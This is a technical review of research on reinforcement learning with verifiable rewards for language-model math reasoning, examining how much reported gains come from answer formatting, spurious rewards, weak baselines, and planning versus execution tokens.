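To test whether code caused the gain, Shao and colleagues rewarded a boxed answer only if the response did not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped improving the model, while a reward for correct answers still did under the same ban. This suggests that format alone contributed little. But the ban also forced the model away from writing code, its more accurate method, which could have hidden a real gain from format.

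Results with other prompts are another reason to doubt that format explains the early climb. With the standard prompt, the checker could read 78.9% of the untrained model's answers. A prompt that only introduced the question as a math problem lowered this to 72.1% but raised accuracy to 55.8%. A paragraph of placeholder Latin raised accuracy to 68.8%, with 84.1% of answers readable. The model was therefore more accurate before training, with placeholder Latin in its prompt, than after 300 steps of format training with the standard prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared scores in reinforcement learning papers with standardised evaluations, argue that a trained model should at least beat a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

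Repetition also seems to matter in these runs. Shao and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for any response in which no string appeared more than ten times, whether or not the answer was boxed or correct. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models but did little or nothing for models from other families.

Random rewards probably work through clipping. Their average advantage is zero, so their effects should cancel out over many updates, but clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones, which favours habits the model already has. Without clipping, the team found no reliable gain, though some seeds improved by chance. Clipping can't explain the results of Xin and colleagues, who made one update per batch. They also ran the format-and-length reward with clipping switched off, and that run averaged 55.0, compared with 56.8 in the original.

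*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes such gains in Qwen2.5 to memorised answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterward. But the model may also get a question right because it has stopped looping or started putting its answer in a box, so this criterion could mistake a format gain for memorisation.

The gains depend strongly on the model family. The format reward helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models but generally not Llama or OLMo models. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with it, but gained 8.9 points when the team also barred Python, which the model used often and badly. OctoThinker, which derives from Llama, improved with the format reward of Xin and colleagues. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams used different prompts for models outside the Qwen family and OctoThinker had received extra training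 before the run.

The two studies' results are harder to reconcile on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5. Xin and colleagues report that scores rose from 3.3% to 16.7% with both the format-only and the correctness reward. Shao and colleagues, who averaged eight attempts per problem, found that rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, while the other rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Their result deserves more weight, because the rise Xin and colleagues report amounts to four problems in a single greedy pass. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that even random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without real improvements in capability.

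### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the correctness reward but trained on one problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. They used the same number of rollouts and the same length limit as Xin and colleagues. Accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with a set of 1,209 problems that included this one.

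Another problem that worked well on its own asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model usually got as far as the last step, the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key had 12.8. In 128 samples, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% were 12.8. The reward therefore mostly trained it to prefer a slightly less accurate number, which seems unlikely to teach algebra or geometry.

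Wang and colleagues say that for some training problems, most of the improvement may come from fixing the format of the base model's answers, and that format fixing also explains a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set. By contrast, they say, training on problems like the sail one seems to do more than fix the format. In the sail run, accuracy on the training problem was close to 100% before step 100, but the average over six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540, which is too late for a quick format fix to be the cause.

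The team also trained the model without a reward, using only a term that encourages higher token entropy. This raised the same model's accuracy on MATH500 by 27.4 points, to about 63%. Xin and colleagues got 63.0% from the same base model with the format-only reward. Higher entropy may help the model break out of loops, though the matching scores could be a coincidence.

Wang and colleagues also report gains on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on a wider range of models, it worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on others. But they left out the entropy term and used the sail problem for every model, although Wang and colleagues had chosen it from the training history of a Qwen model. These changes could lower accuracy even within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH500 in their version, compared with 71.2% for the checkpoint that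 Wang and colleagues released.

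## Separating format gains from better answers

A second training run with a format reward is a costly way to estimate how much of a gain is format, and the estimate includes everything else that the reward changes. Researchers can also work from the model's outputs. Measured accuracy is the product of two quantities that they can log at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through a run):

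measured accuracy = P(answer readable) × P(correct given readable)

An answer is readable if the answer extractor can find it. Suppose half of a model's answers are readable at the start of training and 60% of those are correct. Measured accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If training raises the readable share to 95%, measured accuracy nearly doubles to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, even though readable answers are no more likely to be correct than before.

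Whether the model has improved depends on what was in the unreadable responses. If they contained answers in the wrong place, and 60% of those answers were right, the model was as good at the start as at the end. If they looped or hit the length limit before reaching an answer, the model now finishes problems it used to leave unfinished, which is a real but modest improvement. Accuracy among readable answers can even fall without the model getting worse. If only 40% of the misplaced answers were right, making most of them readable would lower that accuracy from 60% to about 51%.

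### The same outputs scored twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separates misplaced answers from better ones by scoring every output twice. The study uses released base models and the models that other teams trained from them with RLVR, and has both models in each pair answer the same questions. One set of scores comes from extractors copied from public evaluation and training code. The other comes from a single fixed extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text and counts a response without one as wrong. This gives three quantities:

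reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, both under a public extractor

format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor

format share = format gain / reported gain

On a question about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the trained model's gain is 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with one fixed to accept both forms. The difference of 20.8 points is the format gain, and its share of the 30.6 points, the format share, is 68%.

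Even the 9.8 is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, another public extractor found the right answer, usually an option written out on its own line.

The main result pools ARC-Challenge with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two sets of exam questions on many subjects. All three are multiple choice and out of domain, meaning outside the mathematics that the reward checked. Across four pairs of 7B models, the reported gain averaged 22.5 points, compared with 4.0 under the fixed extractor. The pooled format share is 82%. Among answers that the fixed extractor could find, the share in responses with a box rose from 29.5% to 66.9% in these pairs. With two more pairs included, it rose from 26.6% to 58.3%.

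Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the result needed an independent check. Two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or which model had written each one, and a third settled their disagreements. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. They almost always agreed with the fixed extractor when it found an answer, but when it found none, the answers they recovered were more often correct for the trained models. The sample is too small to distinguish 77% from 82%, and no person has read the responses.

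The 82% depends a lot on the choice of public extractor. On the ARC-Challenge outputs above, the reported gain is 1.0 point instead of 30.6 with the extractor from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code, which also accepts letters in the text. With another, which searches for a line beginning "Answer:", there is a loss of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the pooled gain comes from extractors that look for a boxed answer first. The repositories these extractors come from do not use them on most of these benchmarks, so the 82% is not an estimate for published scores. It also covers only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, which tends to favour those with a large format gain. When every non-zero gain is included, the share is 75%.

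### Why mathematics looks different

The format gain nearly disappears on free-form mathematics, where the model writes out its answer instead of choosing a letter. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the average gain is 9.7 points with the extractors that take the last box and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. Both the base and the trained models boxed 96–97% of their readable answers, so training had little room to increase boxing.

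The format gain was also nearly absent in a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and the model that the DAPO team trained from it. On out-of-domain multiple choice, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model boxed 99% of its answers when the prompt asked for a box, and the trained model boxed 15% when the prompt didn't ask for one. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. One pair can't show whether the difference comes from size, the training recipe or the base model.

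The result for mathematics seems to conflict with the format-only run of Xin and colleagues, which matched the correctness run for about 15 steps. Lyu compares only the start and end of training, so the study can't show when a phase occurred. This limit doesn't explain the disagreement, because answers that moved into the box during the first 15 steps would normally still be there at the end and be included in the format gain.

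A better explanation is that the two studies count different things as format. A format reward also teaches a model to stop repeating itself and to finish before the length limit. Lyu's fixed extractor marks an unfinished response from either model wrong, so if training leads the model to finish more of its responses, the improvement counts as better answers.

A pilot in the same study shows how much this can matter. On MMLU, with a different prompt, the fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses and 75.8% of the trained model's. Of those answers, 55.8% and 56.7% were correct, respectively. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives overall accuracies of 30.6% and 43.0%. Nearly 12 points of this 12.4-point gain come from stating an answer more often. Lyu's format gain includes none of those points, but a format reward could plausibly have produced most of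 them.

Both results can therefore hold for the same base model. If the model already boxes its answers, its early gains in mathematics are more likely to come from finishing responses than from moving answers into the box. A model whose initial outputs are further from the format the checker requires has more format to learn. Lyu cites a report in which Xiaomi's language model team observed that the first steps of their own run mainly taught the model to suit the answer extraction program.

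### A model that rarely used the required format

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions but still had plenty of format to learn. The reward was for correct answers inside either a box or a pair of answer tags. They scored the outputs both strictly, requiring one of these wrappers, and leniently, accepting the right answer anywhere.

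| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| At the end of a short GRPO run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with formatting features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would mean that the model got 15 more problems right under strict scoring and four more under lenient scoring. Most of the strict gain therefore comes from format, and the gain of four problems could be noise. In four GRPO runs with different training data, strict accuracy on GSM8K rose by 12 to 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5 to 10. Format accounts for 43% to 78% of those strict gains. The run trained on GSM8K also gained 13 points on MATH-500 under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring, so most of the gain that transferred came from format.

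To see how the model changed internally, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, many of which people can label by the text that activates them. They trained one autoencoder on data from the starting model and 12 later checkpoints, so that each feature had the same definition in all of them. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters, paragraph breaks and the openings of new steps. When these features were added to the starting model without any training, it matched the trained model within the margin of error (last row of the table), which is good evidence that the features cause the format gain.

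About 86% of the growth in features came within the first 50 steps of a 600-step run. Du and colleagues conclude that formatting changes first and reasoning improves more slowly. The timing is imprecise because the team saved no checkpoint between steps 0 and 50. The distinction between formatting and reasoning is also debatable, since arithmetic operators are arguably part of doing a calculation, not of presenting it. Nearly half of the trained model's responses still lacked a wrapper, so the change in behaviour lagged well behind the growth in features.

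Du and colleagues attribute the plateau in this run to their schedule, which gradually reduced the learning rate, the size of each update. When they restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the wrapper appeared in 98.3% of responses. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in the same evaluation. If the plateau checkpoint resembled the trained model in the table, the early change was mostly in format, but about half of the improvement in wrapper use came after the plateau, along with most of the improvement in answers.

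The team also removed features from trained models. Removing a set of formatting features changed lenient accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing a set of arithmetic features cut it from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K. This supports treating format and calculation as separate skills, at least in a 1.5B model, but the same test was inconclusive at 3B and 7B.

### When the starting score is too low

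A format gain can also arise because researchers test the base model under poor conditions. Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than official or standardised evaluations did. They list prompt format, answer parsing, sampling temperature, length limits and a lack of worked examples as possible causes.

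A standardised evaluation of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 gave 64.3%, about 15 points more than Shao and colleagues reported. That is slightly above the score their format-only run reached after training.

That comparison uses a different evaluation for each model. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), pointed out that a better evaluation might add the same 15 points to the trained models, leaving the gains intact. The authors agreed that re-evaluating all the models would be better, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers had not released the trained weights.

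The product formula gives a reason to doubt that the base and trained models would gain equally. A better extractor can recover only the correct answers that the old one missed, and a trained model whose answers are nearly all readable has few left to recover. Changes to the prompt or temperature have less predictable effects, but in Xin and colleagues' results, switching from greedy decoding to sampling helped the same base model much more than the model trained for correctness, which gained only 1.0 point.

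Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In one comparison by Du and colleagues, examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the base model's accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. The gain from examples was therefore nearly as large as the gain from training on GSM8K, but only about a third as large on MATH-500.

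### A lower bound on better answers

In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate real improvement from numbers that a training run can log. They trained Qwen3-8B and two other models with GRPO on a test-time curriculum, a set of problems selected automatically for their relevance to a particular test. They found that a model that starts out giving many ill-formed responses tends to learn the expected format quickly, so they wanted a measure of progress that excludes this gain.

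A response is well-formed if the extractor can find an answer in it. Latent improvement is the change in the probability that the model's reasoning is correct, whether or not the extractor can find the answer. The bound is

latent improvement ≥ accuracy after training − (initial accuracy / initial share of well-formed answers)

After training, the true rate of correct reasoning is at least the measured accuracy, because some correct reasoning may still end in an unreadable answer. Before training, the true rate is at most the accuracy among well-formed responses, assuming these are at least as likely to be correct as malformed ones. Subtracting the upper limit before training from the lower limit after training gives the smallest improvement consistent with the scores.

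The assumption is plausible when ill-formed responses are mostly truncated attempts at hard problems. It would fail for a model that boxed its guesses and left its more careful answers in the text. The extractor also has to be strict. In the example at the start of this section, a strict extractor gives an initial accuracy among readable answers of 0.30/0.5 = 0.60. Accuracy after training is 0.57, so the lower bound on the improvement is 0.57 − 0.60 = −0.03, which gives no evidence of better reasoning. If a looser extractor picked up stray numbers and found an "answer" in 90% of the initial responses without finding any more correct ones, the initial accuracy would be 0.30/0.9 = 0.33, and the same 0.57 after training would look like an improvement of at least 24 points.

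Hübotter and colleagues report a substantial latent improvement for Qwen3-8B, averaged over their benchmarks. However, they take their main accuracy figures from the highest point of a smoothed curve. If they chose the final accuracy for the bound in the same way, the bound is somewhat too high.

The sampled MATH500 scores from Xin and colleagues provide a more direct test because they include a run with no reward for correct answers. The base model's true accuracy is at most 70.7%, its accuracy among well-formed answers. Training for correctness raised the measured score by 12.3 points to 74.0%, so at least 3.3 points of that gain came from better answers. Format-only training reached 70.1%, which gives a lower bound of −0.6 points. The bound is therefore positive only for the run that rewarded correct answers, though 3.3 points is a small margin.

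Logging the same quantities at every checkpoint could show when a format phase ends. The numbers below are invented and continue the earlier example.

| Step | Readable share | Measured accuracy | Accuracy among readable answers | Bound on improvement since step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.65 | +0.03 |
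| 100 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.70 | +0.09 |

The readable share accounts for the whole gain up to step 20, then levels off. The bound turns positive by step 60, after which format alone can't explain the score. Reasoning may improve for some time before the bound can detect it. The bound is also noisy. With one answer to each of 500 problems, its standard error is nearly 4 points, so the +0.03 at step 60 could be chance, but the +0.09 at step 100 probably reflects better answers.

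The bound is especially loose when few answers are well-formed at the start. In the table, it is −0.30 at step 0, before anything has changed. Measuring from a later checkpoint, when the model has learned more of the format, makes the bound much tighter.

The long run by Du and colleagues shows the difference. Measured from the starting model, the bound is 40.8 − 5.0/0.108, or about −5.5 points, even though lenient accuracy rose by 10.8 points. Measured from the trained model in their table, it is 40.8 − 17.5/0.533, or about +8 points. The second figure is only about one standard error on a test of 120 problems, so finding when the boundary occurs in such a run would require a larger test and more frequent checkpoints.

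## From execution tokens to planning tokens

Format learning accounts for part of a typical gain, mostly early in the run. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives the most detailed account of what follows. Its first author is not the Wang of the single-problem study. The team sorted the tokens of each rollout into planning tokens, which steer the solution, and execution tokens, which carry it out, and followed both through training runs on eight models. In the clearest cases, the model quickly became more certain of its execution tokens, while the variety of its planning phrases kept growing for much longer.

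This is a fair description of those runs but a weak general rule, since the paper describes five models that depart from it. The execution tokens also include formatting, so the early phase may partly be the format learning that other studies found.

Reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on a vast number of human-written solutions. People tend to write solutions in two layers, with a few remarks about what to try and many routine steps in between. Wang and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning brings out this structure because it is an efficient way to solve mathematics problems. To test this, they needed an automatic way to tell the two layers apart.

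### Finding the phrases that steer a solution

The team identifies planning tokens using strategic grams, which are phrases of three to five words that guide the logic of a solution. Some introduce a deduction ("we can use the fact that"), while others open a new branch of the solution ("let's try a different approach") or backtrack to something the model had overlooked ("but the problem mentions that"). Tokens in a strategic gram count as planning tokens, and all others count as execution tokens.

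To build the list of grams, the team first extracted every run of three to five consecutive words from a large corpus of successful solutions. A sentence transformer then turned each run into a vector, placing runs with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby vectors, so "let's try a different approach" could share a cluster with "maybe there is another way".

For each cluster, the team then counted the solutions that contained at least one of its phrases, so a solution that contained "let's try a different approach" ten times counted once. They kept the 20% of clusters with the highest counts, and all the phrases in those clusters became the strategic grams.

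This filter is based on the idea that steering phrases are reusable. A phrase such as "let's consider the case" can appear in almost any solution, while "the area of the triangle" fits only certain problems. But a phrase can be common without steering the solution. The counts below are invented and cover five clusters in 1,000 solutions.

| Typical phrase in the cluster | Solutions that contain the cluster |
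|---|---|
| "the final answer is" | 940 |
| "we can use the fact" | 610 |
| "let's try a different approach" | 420 |
| "the area of the triangle" | 130 |
| "add 5 to both sides" | 90 |

With five clusters, the top 20% is a single cluster, here "the final answer is", which doesn't steer the reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that strategic grams should also be rare within any one solution, but their three-step procedure doesn't check for this. Such a check would not remove the phrase, since most solutions use it only once.

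The published list also contains single words such as "but" and "so", although the definition requires at least three words. The paper gives "so we add 5 to both sides" as an example of a routine step, but if the team applied the list as printed, the "so" in that phrase would count as planning.

To check the list, the team removed a random 30% of the grams, and the training curves kept the same shape. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on a few particular phrases, but it can't reveal an error that runs through the whole list. If the full list has too many stock phrases, a random 70% of it will too. A check by human readers is more informative, and Papernotes' *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the conference version, reports one in which 86% of the identified grams did guide the process or propose a plan. That figure accounts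 for wrong entries in the list but not for planning phrases missing from it.

A short invented solution shows what the labels capture. The problem is again to add the primes below 20, and the list of grams contains the paper's three example phrases. (The first has six words, but two overlapping five-word grams cover it.)

| Text of the solution | Label |
|---|---|
| We can use the fact that | Planning (deduction) |
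| every prime above 2 is odd. The odd numbers below 20 add up to 100. | Execution |
| But the problem mentions that | Planning (backtracking) |
| only primes count, and 1, 9 and 15 are not prime. | Execution |
| Let's try a different approach: | Planning (branching) |
| list the primes and add them. 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77. | Execution |

The rule labels the new plan in this solution, "list the primes and add them", as execution because those words are too specific to this problem to be on the list. The planning label therefore marks announcements of a change in direction, while most of the plan's content is labeled execution. If a model switched to a better method without announcing it, its planning tokens would show no change. It would appear to plan more if it learned to write "let's try a different approach" before repeating the same method.

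### The four measures

Wang and colleagues followed confidence in the two kinds of token with two measures, and variety in what the model writes with two more.

Relative perplexity is the perplexity of one kind of token divided by its value at the start of training:

relative perplexity at step t = perplexity at step t / perplexity at step 0

Relative perplexity is perplexity divided by its starting value, which lets the team compare how fast execution and planning tokens change even though planning tokens are harder to predict. If the perplexity of execution tokens falls from 1.25 to 1.10, their relative perplexity falls from 1 to 0.88. If the perplexity of planning tokens falls from 2.0 to 1.8, their relative perplexity falls from 1 to 0.90. But perplexity cannot go below 1, so in this example the execution curve could not fall below 0.80, while the planning curve could reach 0.50. A curve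 that starts near its floor will flatten early whether or not the model has moved on to learning something else.

Token entropy, the model's uncertainty before it picks the next token, is the other measure of confidence. It may add little evidence beyond perplexity. When a model samples text at a temperature of 1, the average negative log-probability of its own tokens is an estimate of its entropy. If Wang and colleagues computed perplexity on the model's current rollouts, the two curves would fall together, apart from small differences caused by sorting the tokens into kinds. They describe the model as becoming "confidently correct" in its procedural steps, but the curves measure only its confidence, not whether the steps are right.

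Semantic entropy measures how evenly the model uses its strategic grams. If p_i is the share of all strategic grams that are gram i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose a model uses four phrases, one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each. The common phrase contributes 0.7 × 0.515 ≈ 0.36 bits and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.33, for a total of about 1.36 bits. If the model uses all four equally often, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, for a total of 2 bits. The uneven model is about as varied as one that uses 2.6 phrases equally often, since 2^1.36 ≈ 2.6.

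In this example, semantic entropy rises from 1.36 to 2 bits without any new phrases. It can therefore rise even if training only changes how often the model uses habits it already had, which fits the evidence that base models already reflect on their work. A rise is also not always an improvement, because a model that discovers that one approach works best and uses it most of the time would go from 2 bits to 1.36.

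Semantic entropy may also rise when the model only rewords its phrases. The paper describes the measure as grouping tokens by function, but also as the entropy of a distribution over individual phrases. If paraphrases count separately, splitting one of the four equally common phrases into two equally common wordings raises the entropy from 2 to 2.25 bits, even though the model's strategies stay the same.

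The last measure is the conditional entropy of the routine steps that follow a strategic gram. It is an average over strategic grams s, weighted by how often the model uses each:

conditional entropy = Σ p(s) × (entropy of the next procedural phrase after s)

For example, suppose a model uses two strategic grams equally often. After one, it always continues with the same phrase, which gives 0 bits. After the other, it chooses evenly between two phrases, which gives 1 bit. The conditional entropy is the average, 0.5 bits. This measure helps distinguish more varied planning from text that is more varied overall. If the model were just writing more random text, the steps after each strategic gram should also become more varied.

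### What the curves show

The team trained the text models on the DAPO and DeepScaleR problem sets, and the models that also read images on the visual problems in ViRL39K. The curves come from training with GRPO, using the looser upper clip from *DAPO*. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team also filtered out groups that gave no signal, because so many advantages were zero.

In the models the paper presents as representative, the relative perplexity of execution tokens drops steeply at the start of training and then flattens. Their token entropy also falls early and stays below that of planning tokens throughout training. This gap supports the way the team sorted the tokens, since a choice of direction should be less predictable than a line of arithmetic. But it provides little evidence about the timing of the phases, because it is present from start to finish.

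Semantic entropy rises steadily in the Qwen models but starts rising only later in Llama. As it rises, responses get longer and held-out accuracy keeps improving, while conditional entropy stays about level. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has settled on how to carry out routine steps and is finding new ways to combine them. They interpret "aha moments" as signs of a model picking up a new strategy, and longer responses as the result of more planning and checking.

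Base models made large accuracy gains over whole runs. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 55.6% to 77.6%, and Qwen3-4B-Base from 63.8% to 83.0%. On AIME 2024, where the team averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem, the models rose from 3.5% to 16.3% and from 9.4% to 24.9%, respectively. Wang and colleagues don't divide these gains between the phases. They mark the phases on the plots but give no step ranges or rule for where each phase ends, so another team could not check whether its own run changed phase at the same point.

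The paper's abstract says that the bottleneck "decisively shifts", but the detailed results describe two overlapping phases. The project page by Wang and colleagues adds that semantic entropy rises either from the start or from a turning point. When it rises from the start, planning phrases become more varied while execution is still improving. The boundary in such a run is where the execution curves flatten and the planning curve becomes the main one still moving. Two independent skills learned at different speeds would produce the same pattern. The later rise in Llama's semantic entropy looks more like one phase following another.

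The match between semantic entropy and accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate, such as response length and electricity use. A stronger test is to change how the model learns its planning tokens and see whether accuracy changes too, which is part of the motivation for the team's algorithm, HICRA.

The study makes a convincing case that falling average token entropy doesn't necessarily mean a model has stopped trying different approaches. Planning tokens are too rare to move the average much. More than half of them are among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but they make up less than 10% of that group, which implies that fewer than 6% of all tokens are planning tokens. Suppose they are 5% and their entropy rises from 0.8 to 1.0, while that of execution tokens falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The average drops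 from 0.325 to 0.24, even though the model has become less predictable when it chooses a direction. In practice, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's token entropy stayed nearly flat while its semantic entropy rose steadily.

### Models that skip a phase

Wang and colleagues call the two-phase pattern consistent across their eight models, but their appendix describes a good deal of variation.

| Model | Execution tokens | Planning phrases |
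|---|---|---|
| Qwen models in the main figure | Early fall in perplexity and entropy, then flat | Variety rises steadily |
| Llama in the main figure | Early fall, then flat | Variety turns upward later |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base in the appendix | Account for almost all the early change | No shift towards planning |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Early phase brief or absent | Variety rises almost at once |
| MiMO-VL-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | Early phase brief or absent | Variety rises almost at once |
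| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | No distinct early phase | Exploration from the start |

The last four rows cover five models. If all five are among the eight, that leaves only three in which both phases could appear clearly and in order.

The team explains the Qwen3-4B-Instruct result by arguing that a strong model already has the low-level skills and mainly has to adapt to the format. This is plausible, since the model scored 94.6% on MATH-500 before training. For the two vision-language models, the team suggests that current models learn the public training sets quickly. Both explanations fit the idea that the execution phase ends when execution is reliable, but the team proposed them after seeing the curves and did not measure reliability separately. A model with a short early phase might have had little to learn, or it might have learned execution and planning at the same time.

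The Llama results are harder to reconcile. According to the main figure's caption, semantic entropy in Llama eventually rises. According to the appendix, Llama-3.1-8B-Base never shifts to planning, and its performance stagnates and then declines. But another passage in the appendix lists Llama-3.1-8B among the models with steady and significant gains in accuracy. These statements could all be true if they refer to different versions, since the team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that case, the rise in the main figure may not apply to the base model.

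The proposed cause of Llama's stagnation is also hard to reconcile with the main theory, in which reliable execution gives the model a foundation for planning. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the standard Llama models, the intense early focus on procedure destroys the variety of strategies, so that by the time the model can calculate reliably it has settled on simple patterns. If so, the execution phase would help planning in one model family and hinder it in another. Both effects may exist, but a theory that allows both needs a way to predict which will be stronger.

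The distilled Llama comes closest to testing what happens when a model learns execution before the run. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on solutions written with R1, and it explored planning phrases from the start of the run, as one would expect if execution had been the obstacle. But R1's solutions are full of reconsideration and checking as well as correct algebra, so the fine-tuning taught planning as well as execution. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the model on plain calculations with no strategic phrases.

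### Format and response limits in these runs

Wang and colleagues count formatting tokens as execution tokens, so the early drop in perplexity could come from learning the format rather than from better arithmetic. A model that learns to box its answer and use the expected LaTeX will become more certain of those tokens within a few updates. Wang and colleagues also list formatting among the skills of the early phase, and they write on their project page that strong models often need only a minimal adjustment of formatting tokens. For those models, the rest of the execution phase may consist almost entirely of learning the format.

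The accuracy curves share this problem, since the evaluation accepts an answer only in a box. An early gain could come from more answers in boxes, better calculation or both. Du and colleagues' work on a small Qwen model suggests both, because features for formatting and arithmetic grew together in that model. Plotting perplexity for boxes and delimiters separately from perplexity for numbers and operators would show whether the supposed sequence of format, execution and planning has three phases or two in these runs. The team could do this with rollouts alone.

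The limit on response length also changed during training. In every experiment, the team raised the context length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens once more than 20% of responses were hitting the limit. In R1-Zero, a similar increase came with a jump in both accuracy and length. Here the increase depends on response length, so it would come at different steps in different runs, and not at all in runs with short responses. Responses must already have been long to trigger it, so the higher limit can't have started the growth in length, but it could well have prolonged that growth by letting long attempts finish and earn rewards.

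Raising the length limit could also affect semantic entropy. Phrases that introduce a check or a second attempt tend to come late in a solution, where a tight limit cuts them off. When the limit rises, more of these phrases appear in the rollouts, and the strategic grams become more varied even if the model's policy hasn't changed. Marking the step of each increase on the plots would show how much of the planning phase came afterward.

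### Why the bottleneck could shift

Wang and colleagues argue that execution comes first because a single calculation error can ruin a whole solution. A simple product, which is an illustration and not a formula from their paper, makes the argument precise. Suppose a model chooses a good plan with probability P(good plan) and then has to carry out n steps, each of which succeeds with probability q. If a bad plan never works and the steps are independent, then

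P(correct) = P(good plan) × qⁿ

If P(good plan) is 0.3 and n is 20, a model with q = 0.90 gets through all 20 steps 12% of the time and solves about 4% of problems (0.3 × 0.122). At q = 0.99, it gets through them 82% of the time and solves about 25%. Perfect execution would raise this only to 30%, so any further gain would have to come from better plans.

The table compares two improvements at different levels of q. One halves the chance of an error at each step, and the other raises P(good plan) from 0.3 to 0.4.

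| q | P(correct) | Gain from halving step errors | Gain from better plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.6% | +7.1 points | +1.2 points |
| 0.95 | 10.8% | +7.3 points | +3.6 points |
| 0.99 | 24.5% | +2.6 points | +8.2 points |
| 0.999 | 29.4% | +0.3 points | +9.8 points |

The two improvements are worth the same at about q = 0.97. The shift comes from multiplication alone, with no skill appearing suddenly at that point and no need for the model to detect that execution is good enough. The shift is also gradual, which fits overlapping phases better than a decisive change. A different comparison, such as raising P(good plan) to 0.5, would put the crossover elsewhere.

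The product also suggests how execution could affect the learning of plans. GRPO can favour a good plan only if rollouts that use it earn more reward than rollouts that don't. In this model, a good plan raises the chance of success from zero to qⁿ, so the difference in average reward is 12 points at q = 0.90 and 82 points at q = 0.99. In groups of eight rollouts, about 74% contain no correct answer at q = 0.90 and so provide no learning signal, compared with about 10% at q = 0.99. The theory therefore predicts that training a model to calculate reliably beforehand would make it learn good plans sooner.

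Several of the exceptions fit the formula. A model that starts with high q should have a short execution phase or none. A model whose chance of finding a good plan stays fixed should improve for a while and then level off, as Llama-3.1-8B-Base did, although the formula can't explain its later decline. On easy problems, where almost any plan works, P(good plan) is close to 1 and better execution could account for the entire gain. The timing of a boundary would therefore depend on the training problems as much as on the model.

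The same formula gives reason to doubt that much execution was left to learn. Since P(good plan) can't exceed 1, qⁿ must be at least as high as the starting accuracy. If every MATH-500 problem took 20 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, at 55.6%, would need a q of at least 0.971, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at 94.6%, at least 0.997. The base model would then start at or beyond the crossover in the example, even without counting the answers it lost to formatting. This is only a rough check, because real problems vary in length and the training problems were harder than many of those in MATH-500. But it suggests that for a modern base model, the early phase may have more to do with format and consistency than with learning to calculate.

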